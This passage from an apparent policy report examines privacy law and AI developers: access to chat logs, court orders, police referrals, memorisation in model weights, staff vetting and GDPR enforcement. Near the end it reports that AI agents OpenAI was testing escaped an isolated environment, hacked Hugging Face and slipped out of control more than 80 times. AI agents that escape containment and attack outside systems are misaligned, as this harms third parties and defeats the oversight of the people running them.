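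The protection is weaker than end-to-end encryption between two phones, because users must still trust the chip's manufacturer and the software inside the sealed environment. Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and was attached to a server's memory. The attack can't be carried out remotely, but someone working in the data centre might be able to do it.

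The main drawback for misuse monitoring is that nobody can check a flag by reading the chat. In the earlier example, a provider that suspended every account behind the 5,800 remaining flags would be wrong about 86% of the time. It would need a far more accurate classifier, or would have to act only on repeated alerts and let some attackers continue for longer. If it discovered a new attack method in March, it couldn't search February's chats for earlier cases unless somebody had stored those chats in a form the sealed software could reopen.

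Updating the monitoring software is slower too, because each new version has a new fingerprint that users' devices must be set to accept. If the provider publishes the code so that outsiders can confirm what leaves the sealed environment, attackers can also study it for ways to evade the monitoring.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk for OpenAI, Tetali argued that the choice between privacy and safeguards is partly false, because the same hardware can guarantee that a safety check ran and that nobody read the text. This is true of checks a computer can complete alone, but it doesn't help with cases that need human judgement, such as whether a question about poison came from a novelist. In those cases, the user would have to agree to show someone the conversation.

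### When a court wants the logs

A developer doesn't fully control who reads the data it keeps. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted chat logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI told users that it normally deleted such chats within 30 days. The order didn't cover API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI didn't keep their data.

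OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025, though it still had to keep those it had already set aside. The dispute then turned to whether it had to hand chats over. According to OpenAI, the newspaper had first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later for 20 million. OpenAI called the demand an invasion of the privacy of people with no connection to the case. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered it to produce the 20 million after removing identifying details. She considered those removals and the court's confidentiality rules sufficient protection, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

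The privacy objection had some force, since chats are hard to anonymise, but the newspaper also had a legitimate need for evidence that only OpenAI held. The dispute shows that when a company stores logs for safety or training, litigants can gain access to them too. Even strong encryption doesn't prevent this, because a judge can order the company to decrypt them.

### Requests from the police and referrals to them

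Police can also use legal process to demand stored chats. Google lists compliance with enforceable government requests among its reasons for processing Gemini data. A provider can check that a request is valid and contest one that is too broad, but it usually has to hand over what a valid order covers. Storing chats for less time leaves less to hand over, which protects both dissidents and fraudsters.

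Referrals to the police raise a different problem, because the developer itself decides whether to make them. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, and that it wasn't referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The threshold proved hard to set. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the suspect's account in June 2025. It had considered alerting the police but judged that the activity didn't meet its threshold.

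A lower threshold might have led to a warning in that case. It would also refer more novelists, angry teenagers and people describing intrusive thoughts to the police, and some of them would stop confiding in the assistant or be harmed in encounters with armed officers. The choice of threshold depends heavily on how many such people there are, and a developer could help by publishing how many referrals it makes and how many turn out to be unfounded. Someone has to read the chat before any referral, so a system that hides conversations from staff rules out referrals except where the customer makes the report.

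### What evaluators need to see

Outside evaluators test whether a developer's safety claims are true. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as four groups that examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's protocols include a scope for each assessment and a secure on-site environment.

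Most of this work doesn't require users' conversations. An evaluator can write its own prompts to test whether a model deceives people, and can plant harmful test chats in the traffic to see how many the monitoring catches. Planted chats may be easier to catch than real ones, though, because the evaluator can only imitate methods it knows about. To estimate what the monitoring misses in practice, someone has to examine a random sample of the chats it did not flag, and nearly all of them will belong to innocent people.

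The loss of privacy can be modest even if the sample is not small. The developer's own approved reviewers could label the chats, and the evaluator could check a few hundred of those labels on site, with names removed. If the evaluator never saw any original chats, it would have to trust the developer's account of its own mistakes. Evaluators, like contractors, are recipients under the GDPR, so the developer's privacy notice should mention them before they see any user data.

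### A worked access table

The table below is the author's proposal for a consumer chat service. The investigator's row borrows from Anthropic's rules for business data on its most capable models. Under those rules, staff can't read retained chats by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after a flag, and a log the reviewers can't alter records each access. The other periods and approvals are suggestions.

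| Role | May see | For how long | Whose approval | Audit record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Account status, payments and error codes; a chat only if the user shares it | Until the ticket closes, or 7 days at most | The user, for each chat | Ticket number, items opened and time, visible to the user |
| Abuse investigator | The flagged chat and related chats from the account; memories only if the case depends on them | 30 days; up to 2 years for a confirmed serious violation | Head of the case team; a second person for memories | Unalterable entry for every chat opened, with the reason |
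| Training engineer | Chats from users who agreed, without names, memories, special categories or messages collected by agents | Up to 12 months, in a workspace that can't send data out | Data team and privacy officer, for each dataset | Dataset version, searches run and attempts to export |
| Outside evaluator | Error rates and test chats; a cleaned sample of real chats if the test needs one | During the assessment, on site only | Heads of safety and privacy, within a written scope | Entry for every chat opened, with a copy for the evaluator |

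The support agent gets the narrowest access because most account problems don't depend on what the user wrote. If the blood-test upload fails, the agent can see that the file was too large without opening it. If the user later asks about an overdose of her medicine and a classifier flags the chat, the investigator can read the chat and the messages around it, but needs a colleague's agreement to open her memory store. If the question turns out to be harmless, the copy in the review queue is deleted after 30 days, and the classifier's score should be deleted with it.

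The training row is the hardest to enforce. Software can't reliably find every mention of an illness, so a developer that promised to exclude health data would sometimes break the promise by accident. It could lower the risk by leaving out whole conversations about health, but the model would then learn less about answering health questions. The 12-month limit is shorter than Anthropic's five years. A research team that needs longer to reproduce an old result should have to justify the extension for that dataset.

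The same limits have to apply to software agents that act on someone's behalf, such as those that leaked OpenAI users' images. An agent that helps a training engineer should have only the engineer's permissions for that task and no outside connection. The log should record the agent's actions separately from the engineer's.

An audit log deters snooping only if somebody examines it. A reviewer outside the team could check a random sample of entries each week, along with those of any employee who opened far more chats than colleagues or looked up a public figure. The log should record which chat an employee opened and why, but not the chat's text, because that would create another copy for a thief to steal. The company also has to keep the log after the chat is gone, since a user may complain months later.

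## Does privacy law strengthen or weaken the protection of model weights?

Privacy law strengthens the protection of model weights if they contain personal data, because Article 32 then applies to them as it does to a chat database. The gain is limited, since the law covers only harm to the people whose data the model has memorised. Other privacy duties can make weights harder to protect by restricting how a developer vets and monitors staff and how long it keeps security records.

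### How personal data gets into weights

Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next token of its training text well. The model mostly does this by learning general patterns, but it can also memorise a passage, meaning the weights hold enough information to reproduce it. Extraction means recovering that passage from the model.

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), by France's privacy regulator, CNIL, lists the main causes of memorisation. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times, such as a celebrity's much-copied biography, and rare records that fit no general pattern, such as those of a patient with an unusual illness. Memorisation is also more likely if the model is large relative to its training data, or if a developer trains it further on personal records.

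Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits for each parameter, or learned number, in their weights. They tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. If the figure also holds for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, that model could memorise about 32 gigabytes. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens (Bortnikov and Gosten, *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, 2026), or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The model could therefore hold well under 1% of its training text word for word, but 32 gigabytes is enough for about 300 million lines of 100 characters, each long enough for a name, an address and a diagnosis.

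Measured rates of memorisation depend heavily on the text. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half the time. It had memorised far less of most other books they tested. In January 2026 Ahmed and colleagues reported recovering 95.8% of the same book almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced both.

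Most private facts appear online less often than Harry Potter, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model would reveal someone's address. When Google tested its Gemma 3 models in 2025, it searched the training passages they reproduced for personal information and found none. Researchers had more success with earlier models, recovering names and phone numbers from OpenAI's GPT-2 by 2021 and more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT in 2023.

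A test that recovers no personal data from a model doesn't show that none can be recovered. If a developer tests 10,000 random passages of personal data from the training set and recovers none, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are recoverable. If the training set contains 100 million such passages, up to about 30,000 could still be recoverable.

### When is a model anonymous?

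The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR, took up the question at the request of Ireland's regulator. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. For the model to qualify, its developer has to show that the data of each person in the training set is very unlikely to be extracted directly from the model or to appear in reply to a query, whether or not the user was looking for it.

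Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people, given the cost, time and available technology. They also have to consider direct access to the model, including by unauthorized outsiders. An output filter that stops a chatbot from repeating home addresses therefore doesn't make the weights anonymous, because a thief could run the model without the filter.

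A developer can support its claim that a model is anonymous by removing personal data before training or by using differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model. It can also make outside access less likely. The EDPB accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than one anybody can use. Good weight security can therefore help a developer's case, although CNIL warns that restricting access doesn't by itself make the risk of someone extracting personal data insignificant.

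CNIL also gives companies a more direct legal reason to make model weights hard to steal. Even if a model isn't anonymous, the use of a system built on it may fall outside the GDPR if the system reliably prevents anyone from recovering personal data. The measures CNIL lists include preventing any user, even a malicious one, from accessing or copying the model by any means reasonably likely to be used. CNIL also suggests encrypting the model, logging access to it and requiring strong authentication.

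If the GDPR applies to a model, the developer must secure it. When someone extracts personal data from the model, the developer has to consider whether this is a breach it must report within 72 hours. Theft of the weights would presumably count too, since the thief would hold the data. Regulators might then learn of thefts that companies could otherwise keep quiet. In serious cases, CNIL may order a developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

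### Hamburg's contrary view

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data-protection regulator (HmbBfDI) reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data, so keeping one on a server isn't processing under the GDPR.

A model splits a name such as Mia Müller into fragments like "Mü" and "ller" and learns how likely one fragment is to follow another. In the Court of Justice's case law, personal data such as an IP address or a vehicle number points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. The HmbBfDI reasons that these fragments and probabilities don't. It also doubts that extraction is a realistic way to identify someone, because extracting data takes skill and money, confirming a result requires the original training data, and breaking through safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

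The argument that a model holds only fragments of text is weak if the model can put those fragments back together. The HmbBfDI rejects a comparison with encrypted text because no key restores the whole training set. But the EDPB's test protects each person separately, so if a model reveals someone's address, it doesn't matter that most of the training text can't be recovered.

The doubts about effort are more convincing for ordinary chatbot users than for thieves. Someone who has stolen a weights file has already broken the law, and Article 32 exists partly to stop such people. The developer has the training data, so it can easily check the model's output against it. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the weights could therefore be personal data for the developer even if an outsider could never tell a real address from an invented one.

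The two regulators differ less in practice than they appear to. The HmbBfDI still applies the GDPR to training and to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and it tells organisations to guard against extraction. But a thief wants the weights file itself, and on the HmbBfDI's view, Article 32 would not cover that file while nobody is running it.

Later guidance has mostly moved away from Hamburg's position. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Bortnikov and Gosten presented the results of the BfDI's consultation in January 2026 and advised assuming, in case of doubt, that personal data remains in the training data. The DSK, the joint body of Germany's data-protection regulators, has listed the use of memorised personal data as a possible subject for new legislation, which suggests its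 members don't consider the existing law clear enough.

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft of its general guidance on anonymous data. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the final version would replace guidance from 2014 and follow *EDPS v SRB*. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

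Courts have disagreed about a similar question in copyright law. The Munich Regional Court ruled that a model which memorises song lyrics has reproduced them (Meese (2025), *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). According to Hogan Lovells, the court considered it irrelevant that the model stores the lyrics as probability values, which weakens the technical half of Hamburg's argument. OpenAI announced an appeal (Härting, *GEMA wins against OpenAI*). A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court had declined to treat an image model's weights as illegal copies of Getty Images' photographs (DWF, *Tech Data Insights* (2025)). Neither judgment decides whether weights are personal data under the GDPR, because both cases concerned copying rather than information about people.

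### How much protection would Article 32 add?

Suppose the EDPB is right and a leading model's weights contain some personal data. If most of that data is already on public websites, the harm relevant under Article 32 is probably modest.

The effect could be small. In the worked budget from the discussion of security spending, if memorised data added $5 million of expected legal liability, the best amount to spend on protecting the weights would rise from $12.1 million to about $12.5 million. That is far below the $42.7 million that would be justified by counting harm to outsiders.

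Privacy law would add no protection for a dangerous model with no recoverable personal data. Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows that training a model without recoverable personal data is possible on a small scale. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy, and its tests detected no memorised text, although the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. A developer that did the same with a leading model would be doing what privacy regulators want. The weights would probably fall outside Article 32, but a thief could do as much damage with them as before.

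The law can also require strict protection for models that pose little danger to the public. CNIL describes a hospital that trains a language model on medical reports to help its doctors write new ones. The model would be of little use to a weapons programme, but its weights might reveal a patient's diagnosis, so they could need stronger protection under Article 32 than those of a far more capable model trained on public text.

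Privacy law therefore gives developers a useful extra reason to secure some weights, and it may bring in regulators when someone steals them. But it can't replace a rule based on what a model can do.

### Regional processing and extra copies

Many European business customers want their data to stay in Europe. A developer that promises only to store chats there can still compute the replies on servers in the United States. If it also promises to compute replies in Europe, it has to keep a working copy of the weights in a European data centre. Since February 2025, OpenAI has offered to store content from eligible ChatGPT business customers in Europe and to handle eligible API requests there.

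Each additional copy of the weights gives attackers another place to steal them. If each site had a 2% chance of theft in a given year, and the risks were independent, four sites would have a 7.8% chance of at least one theft. The real increase could be smaller, because an attacker who broke into a central login system might reach every site.

RAND advised developers in 2024 to keep weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further and confines each weight enclave to a single building. A copy too large for the enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Two people with the highest staff clearance must always be present in the protected area, so a site staffed around the clock would need at least nine, before allowing for holidays. The draft also notes that AI chip makers don't usually design their security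 features to withstand physical attacks, which makes each additional building a greater concern.

The GDPR itself doesn't require companies to process personal data in Europe. They can send it to countries whose protection the European Commission has found adequate, or elsewhere under standard contract terms, with additional safeguards where necessary. In September 2025, the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's current arrangement for certified US companies. If the Court of Justice struck it down, as it did two predecessors, AI developers would face more pressure to keep copies of their model weights in Europe.

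Most of the conflict therefore comes from contracts, and a developer can limit it by choosing what to promise. It could store chats regionally but compute replies centrally, or offer regional processing only for models whose theft would do less harm. If a customer insists on regional processing for the most capable model, the developer should secure the new site to the same standard as its existing sites before copying the weights there, and charge accordingly.

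The promises are documented, but the damage to weight security is only inferred. Large developers run models in many places to get enough chips and shorten response times, so a European copy might exist even without privacy demands. No publicly known theft of a leading model's weights has involved a regional copy. Other laws can discourage such copies. The Munich order bars OpenAI from storing the disputed lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells, and that would cover a model that had memorised them.

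### Vetting and monitoring staff

An employee with access to weights can bypass many of the defences that stop outsiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, with formal insider-threat programmes starting at the third. The top two levels add government-standard vetting of personnel and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

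Thiergart and colleagues propose that every employee complete a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. Employers would repeat the screening every 18 months for the lowest tier of staff and every 13 months for the highest. People in the middle tier would report foreign contacts, the next tier up would also give notice of travel, and the highest tier would accept restrictions that apply after they leave the company. Monitoring would range from periodic criminal-record checks to close observation of how people use the most sensitive systems.

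In Europe, the leading judgment on workplace monitoring is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A Romanian company had recorded an engineer's messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for using its systems for personal purposes. The court found that the Romanian courts hadn't properly protected his right to private life. It held that an employer's rules can't reduce private social life at work to zero.

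The court told national judges to check whether the employer:

- warned staff in advance about the monitoring and its nature
- looked only at the flow of messages or also read them, and for how long
- had a legitimate reason, which must be stronger for reading content
- could have used a less intrusive method
- used the results in proportion to its stated aim
- provided safeguards against abuse

A developer can meet these conditions by focusing its monitoring on the weights. It could tell staff that it records every access to the weight servers, and raise an alarm if someone copies an unusual amount of data. These records would reveal little about anyone's private life. Reading an engineer's personal messages to learn whether she is unhappy at work would be much harder to defend. Even covert monitoring is sometimes lawful. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden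 cameras in a supermarket where the manager had good reason to suspect large thefts.

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries adopt more specific rules for employees' data, including through agreements with unions or works councils. These rules must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in a German case, C-65/23, that such an agreement must still meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity. A developer therefore can't rely on a works council's approval to justify monitoring that the GDPR would otherwise forbid.

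Consent is rarely a safe legal basis for vetting employees, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. The more likely basis is legitimate interests, for which the EDPB sets out three steps. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same result. The employer must also weigh its interest against the rights of the people affected. Protecting weights from theft easily meets the first condition. It is harder to show that a detailed questionnaire about private life is necessary for a receptionist who has no access to the weights. Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private employer can collect criminal records only where EU or national law specifically permits it.

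A developer can most easily reconcile privacy law with staff vetting by reserving the deepest checks for the few people who could take the weights. If 50 of its 4,000 employees have such access, it can explain why it checks those 50 people's finances, and it avoids compiling sensitive files on the other 3,950. Where a state requires or carries out the vetting, national legislation can provide a firmer legal basis for it. Thiergart and colleagues expect that private vetting may not be enough at SL5 and that governments may have to help.

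Data minimisation can also protect the weights as well as the staff, because smaller personnel files reveal less if they are stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from its Office of Personnel Management, many of them from SF-86 security-clearance forms. A foreign intelligence service that stole a similar archive from an AI developer would learn which of the people responsible for the weights had debts or relatives abroad.

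Regulators have enforced these limits against other employers. In 2020 Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million for keeping notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. For AI developers, the conflict is still mostly inferred. The SL5 draft lists equivalent vetting for non-US citizens and foreign offices as an open question. There is no well-known case in which privacy law stopped a developer's insider-threat programme and a theft followed.

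### Deleting records that investigators need

Google reported in September 2025 that intruders it linked to China, using a tool called BRICKSTORM, had remained undetected in victims' networks for an average of 393 days. Their targets included technology companies and law firms. Many victims no longer had logs from the start of the intrusion, so investigators couldn't establish how the attackers had got in.

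A company that deletes its logs after a year would lose its record of the first 28 days of an average intrusion of that kind, and those days are often the most informative. Security logs record which employee signed in, from where and when, so they contain personal data and storage limitation applies to them. In 2021, France's regulator recommended that companies generally keep such logs for six months to a year, or longer if they can justify it. A White House memorandum that year required US federal agencies to keep most of theirs for 30 months.

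The GDPR gives companies considerable latitude to keep data longer. Its preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The right to erasure also has exceptions, for instance when a company needs the data for a legal claim. A developer that faces state-backed attackers could reasonably keep records of access to its weights for two or three years, and cite how long known intrusions have lasted as evidence. It would be harder to justify the same period for a log of every website an employee visits.

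Users' deletion requests affect the protection of weights less than they affect misuse monitoring, because a log of access to the weight servers doesn't contain chats. The requests have a larger effect when an attack comes through a prompt or an uploaded file. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep samples of malicious content to study how it works and improve their detectors. If a sample came from a user's upload, the developer could often remove the account details and any personal passages and keep only the part that shows the attack.

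Some security logs are hard to edit by design. The SL5 draft calls for tamper-evident records of the checks on its AI hardware. A common way to build such a log is to include in each entry a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so that removing an entry breaks the chain. A developer can still honour a deletion date by writing people's names into the log only in encrypted form, with a separate key for each person, and destroying the key on that date. Nobody can then read the name, and the chain stays intact.

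Google's investigation documents the harm missing logs can do, but it doesn't attribute their absence to privacy law. Companies also delete logs because storage costs money, or because nobody changed a default setting. The GDPR can even be a reason to keep logs, because it requires a developer to prove that its security was appropriate, which would be hard after a theft without a record of who had opened the weights.

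## Has legal pressure made companies protect user data better?

European regulators have been able to fine companies for poor security under the GDPR since May 2018. No leading AI developer is publicly known to have paid a fine for failing to secure its users' conversations. Most cases against AI developers concern poor transparency, missing age checks or training on personal data without a legal basis. These cases are therefore weak evidence on whether the law makes chat databases safer, and the best evidence comes from other industries.

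### Italy's fine on OpenAI

The leading case began with ChatGPT's caching error of March 2023. In November 2024 Italy's data-protection authority, known as the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million, or about 1.58% of its turnover for 2023. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) divides the sum into three parts:

- €9 million for not establishing a legal basis before training, for telling people too little about it and for having no age checks
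- €5.68 million for not properly running a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered
- €320,000 for not notifying the Garante of the breach

Only about 2% of the fine concerned the leak, and that part was for OpenAI's failure to report it. One line of the decision lists Article 32, the GDPR's security duty, but the reasoning relies on Article 33, the duty to notify. The Garante considered this violation minor. The leak could have affected at most 440 Italian users, it exposed no sensitive categories of data, and OpenAI quickly fixed the fault, which was in an open-source library. OpenAI had also reported the leak to a regulator, though not one with authority over the case.

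South Korea's regulator examined the same error in 2023 and fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for reporting it late.

OpenAI told the Garante that it was a small research organisation with limited resources. The Garante replied that a lack of resources doesn't excuse violations, and that a company has to build an organisation suited to what it does.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the entire decision, including the fine, because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed by that date. The judge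 ruled that because the Garante hadn't made a final decision by then, it should have sent the file to Ireland.

The court didn't examine OpenAI's other objections. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed that the court never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the law. The annulment therefore doesn't clear OpenAI, but it means the best-known privacy fine on an AI developer cost the company only its own legal expenses and the price of a bank guarantee.

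The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summed up the European record as one fine and "zero survivors". That count leaves out the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The Garante again cited legal basis, transparency and age checks.

### DeepSeek

Three regulators acted against DeepSeek in the months after Wiz found its open database. In January 2025 Italy's regulator, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. South Korea's regulator had new downloads of the app suspended from February to April, and found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, abroad without their consent. In June, Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported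 the app to Apple and Google as illegal because it transferred personal data to China without adequate protection.

None of these actions was mainly about the open database. An order to stop sending chats to China may protect users from the Chinese state, but it doesn't require a company to password-protect its servers.

### What regulators raise before a launch

The Irish regulator, which would now lead on OpenAI, has worked mostly through advice. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in September that it had dealt with companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek, over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of these contacts ended in recommendations. According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, a deputy commissioner said in May that AI accounted for 25% of the regulator's dealings with data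 controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that work.

Security isn't prominent in the results. The regulator credits its supervision with improvements in lawful basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. Its full report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026), discusses those subjects, the right to object and automated decisions separately, but has no separate discussion of security. Woollacott (2026) wrote in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the unit's "decisions" involved transparency, but the report's figures count recommendations, which are closer to advice than to rulings.

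This does not show that these companies had good security. They approach the Irish unit voluntarily, usually before launch, to discuss plans and risk assessments, which would not include a database left open by mistake. The advice on data minimisation may also help security indirectly.

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has also obtained promises from AI companies. In October 2026 ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, agreed to improve transparency, strengthen users' rights and assess their safeguards more rigorously, according to SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection*. The promise about safeguards could cover security, but the commitments arose from concerns about using personal data for training.

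### American investigations

Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms. The agency wanted records on safety incidents and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* (2026). A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean the FTC has found a violation. The investigation could still extend to the security of user data under the FTC's power to police deceptive practices.

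In 2023 the camera company Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, used the videos to train algorithms without consent and neglected basic defences against hackers. An AI developer with loose controls over its chat database could face the same three allegations.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, relies instead on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared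 to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint's introduction mentions sensitive health information, but this was in foreign government databases that OpenAI's agents allegedly attacked. The introduction contains no allegation that OpenAI left its own users' chats exposed.

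California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, along with an injunction and the surrender of profits, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026). The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted one for each of a million Californians OpenAI had misled, the penalty would be $5 billion.

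Other states' announcements are easy to misread as actions over the protection of user data. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) refers in its full title to a "massive" data breach, but the subpoena concerns OpenAI's oversight of the model that hacked Hugging Face. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers about the same incident. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under a law on unfair trade practices. The suit alleges that ChatGPT collects user data from minors without meaningful parental oversight, which is a complaint about collecting data rather than protecting it.

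| Action | Main legal ground | Was the security of user data at issue? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, OpenAI | Legal basis, transparency, age checks, disobeying an order | Only through the unreported breach | €15 million fine annulled |
| South Korea, OpenAI | Late breach notice | Only through the late notice | 3.6 million won fine |
| Italy, South Korea and Berlin, DeepSeek | Transparency and transfers abroad | Not mainly | Restrictions, no known fine |
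| Ireland, about 180 AI products | Mostly transparency and legal basis | Not prominent | Mostly recommendations |
| FTC, OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible consumer-protection violations | Possibly | Under investigation |
| California, OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | No, mainly the testing of models | Awaiting trial |

### What poor security has cost other companies

Regulators do fine companies in other industries for poor security. The three ICO cases below fall under the GDPR or the nearly identical law that Britain kept after leaving the EU.

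| Company | What thieves took | People affected | First proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Airways, 2020 | Names, addresses and payment cards | About 430,000 | £183.4 million | £20 million |
| Capita, 2025 | Pension, staff and customer records | 6.6 million | £45 million | £14 million |
| 23andMe, 2025 | Ancestry, family and health information | About 156,000 in the UK | £4.6 million | £2.3 million |

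British Airways received the largest reduction. The ICO first based the proposed fine on turnover, using an internal draft procedure, but dropped that method after the airline objected. It then started from £30 million, took off 20% for mitigating factors such as prompt notification, and subtracted another £4 million because of the pandemic. This brought the fine down from about 1.5% of the airline's annual turnover to less than 0.2%.

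Capita, an outsourcing company, had improved its security after the attack, supported the people affected and worked with other authorities. It also admitted liability and agreed not to appeal. 23andMe, which sells genetic tests, was in bankruptcy proceedings when the ICO set its fine. A regulator gains little by taking money from a failing company that still has to protect its customers' DNA records.

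Lower fines for companies that respond well to a breach can be sensible, because they reward companies for helping victims quickly. But a company that expects its fine to be cut by half or more has less reason to invest in preventing breaches.

The fines don't match the privacy ranking well either. They amount to about £47 per person for British Airways, £15 for 23andMe and £2 for Capita, even though 23andMe's records were more sensitive than British Airways' payment card data. Company size and the particular failings explain part of the difference, but an AI developer couldn't infer from these figures that more sensitive data leads to a larger fine per person.

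In Ireland, the largest fines have usually concerned how companies use data. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024*, a law firm's summary, lists fines of €91 million on Meta for storing passwords in readable form and €310 million on LinkedIn for unlawful targeted advertising. The firm's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) records €530.77 million in Irish fines in 2025 and €4.04 billion since May 2018. Nearly all of the 2025 total was a €530 million fine on TikTok over data transfers to China and transparency failures.

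Regulators can also penalize a security failure under provisions other than Article 32. In December 2024 the Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 attack in which intruders stole access tokens for about 29 million Facebook accounts. Of that sum, €240 million was for violating Article 25, the duty to design products with data protection built in, and the rest was for poor breach notices and records. A count of Article 32 cases alone would omit this fine, one of Europe's largest for a product that let attackers into people's accounts.

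Settling private claims can cost a company more than the fines. 23andMe agreed in 2024 to pay $30 million to settle American customers' claims, roughly ten times the fine the ICO later imposed. The credit-reporting company Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million, mostly to compensate consumers, after a breach affecting 147 million people.

The worked security budget assumed that privacy liability raised the expected loss from the chat logs by $80 million. Fines alone would add that much if the developer faced, for instance, a 10% chance of an $800 million penalty, which is far above any known fine for a security failure. A 10% chance of a $20 million fine would add only $2 million, and the best amount to spend on protecting the logs would rise from $4.3 million to $4.6 million. Unless a developer expects large compensation claims, the enforcement record so far supports an increase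 closer to $2 million.

### Do breach-notice laws reduce harm?

The best-known causal study is by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011). Beginning with California in 2003, American states adopted laws in different years that required companies to tell people about data breaches. This let the researchers compare changes in identity theft between states that had just adopted a law and states that hadn't yet. They used identity theft reports made to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, and controlled for fixed differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

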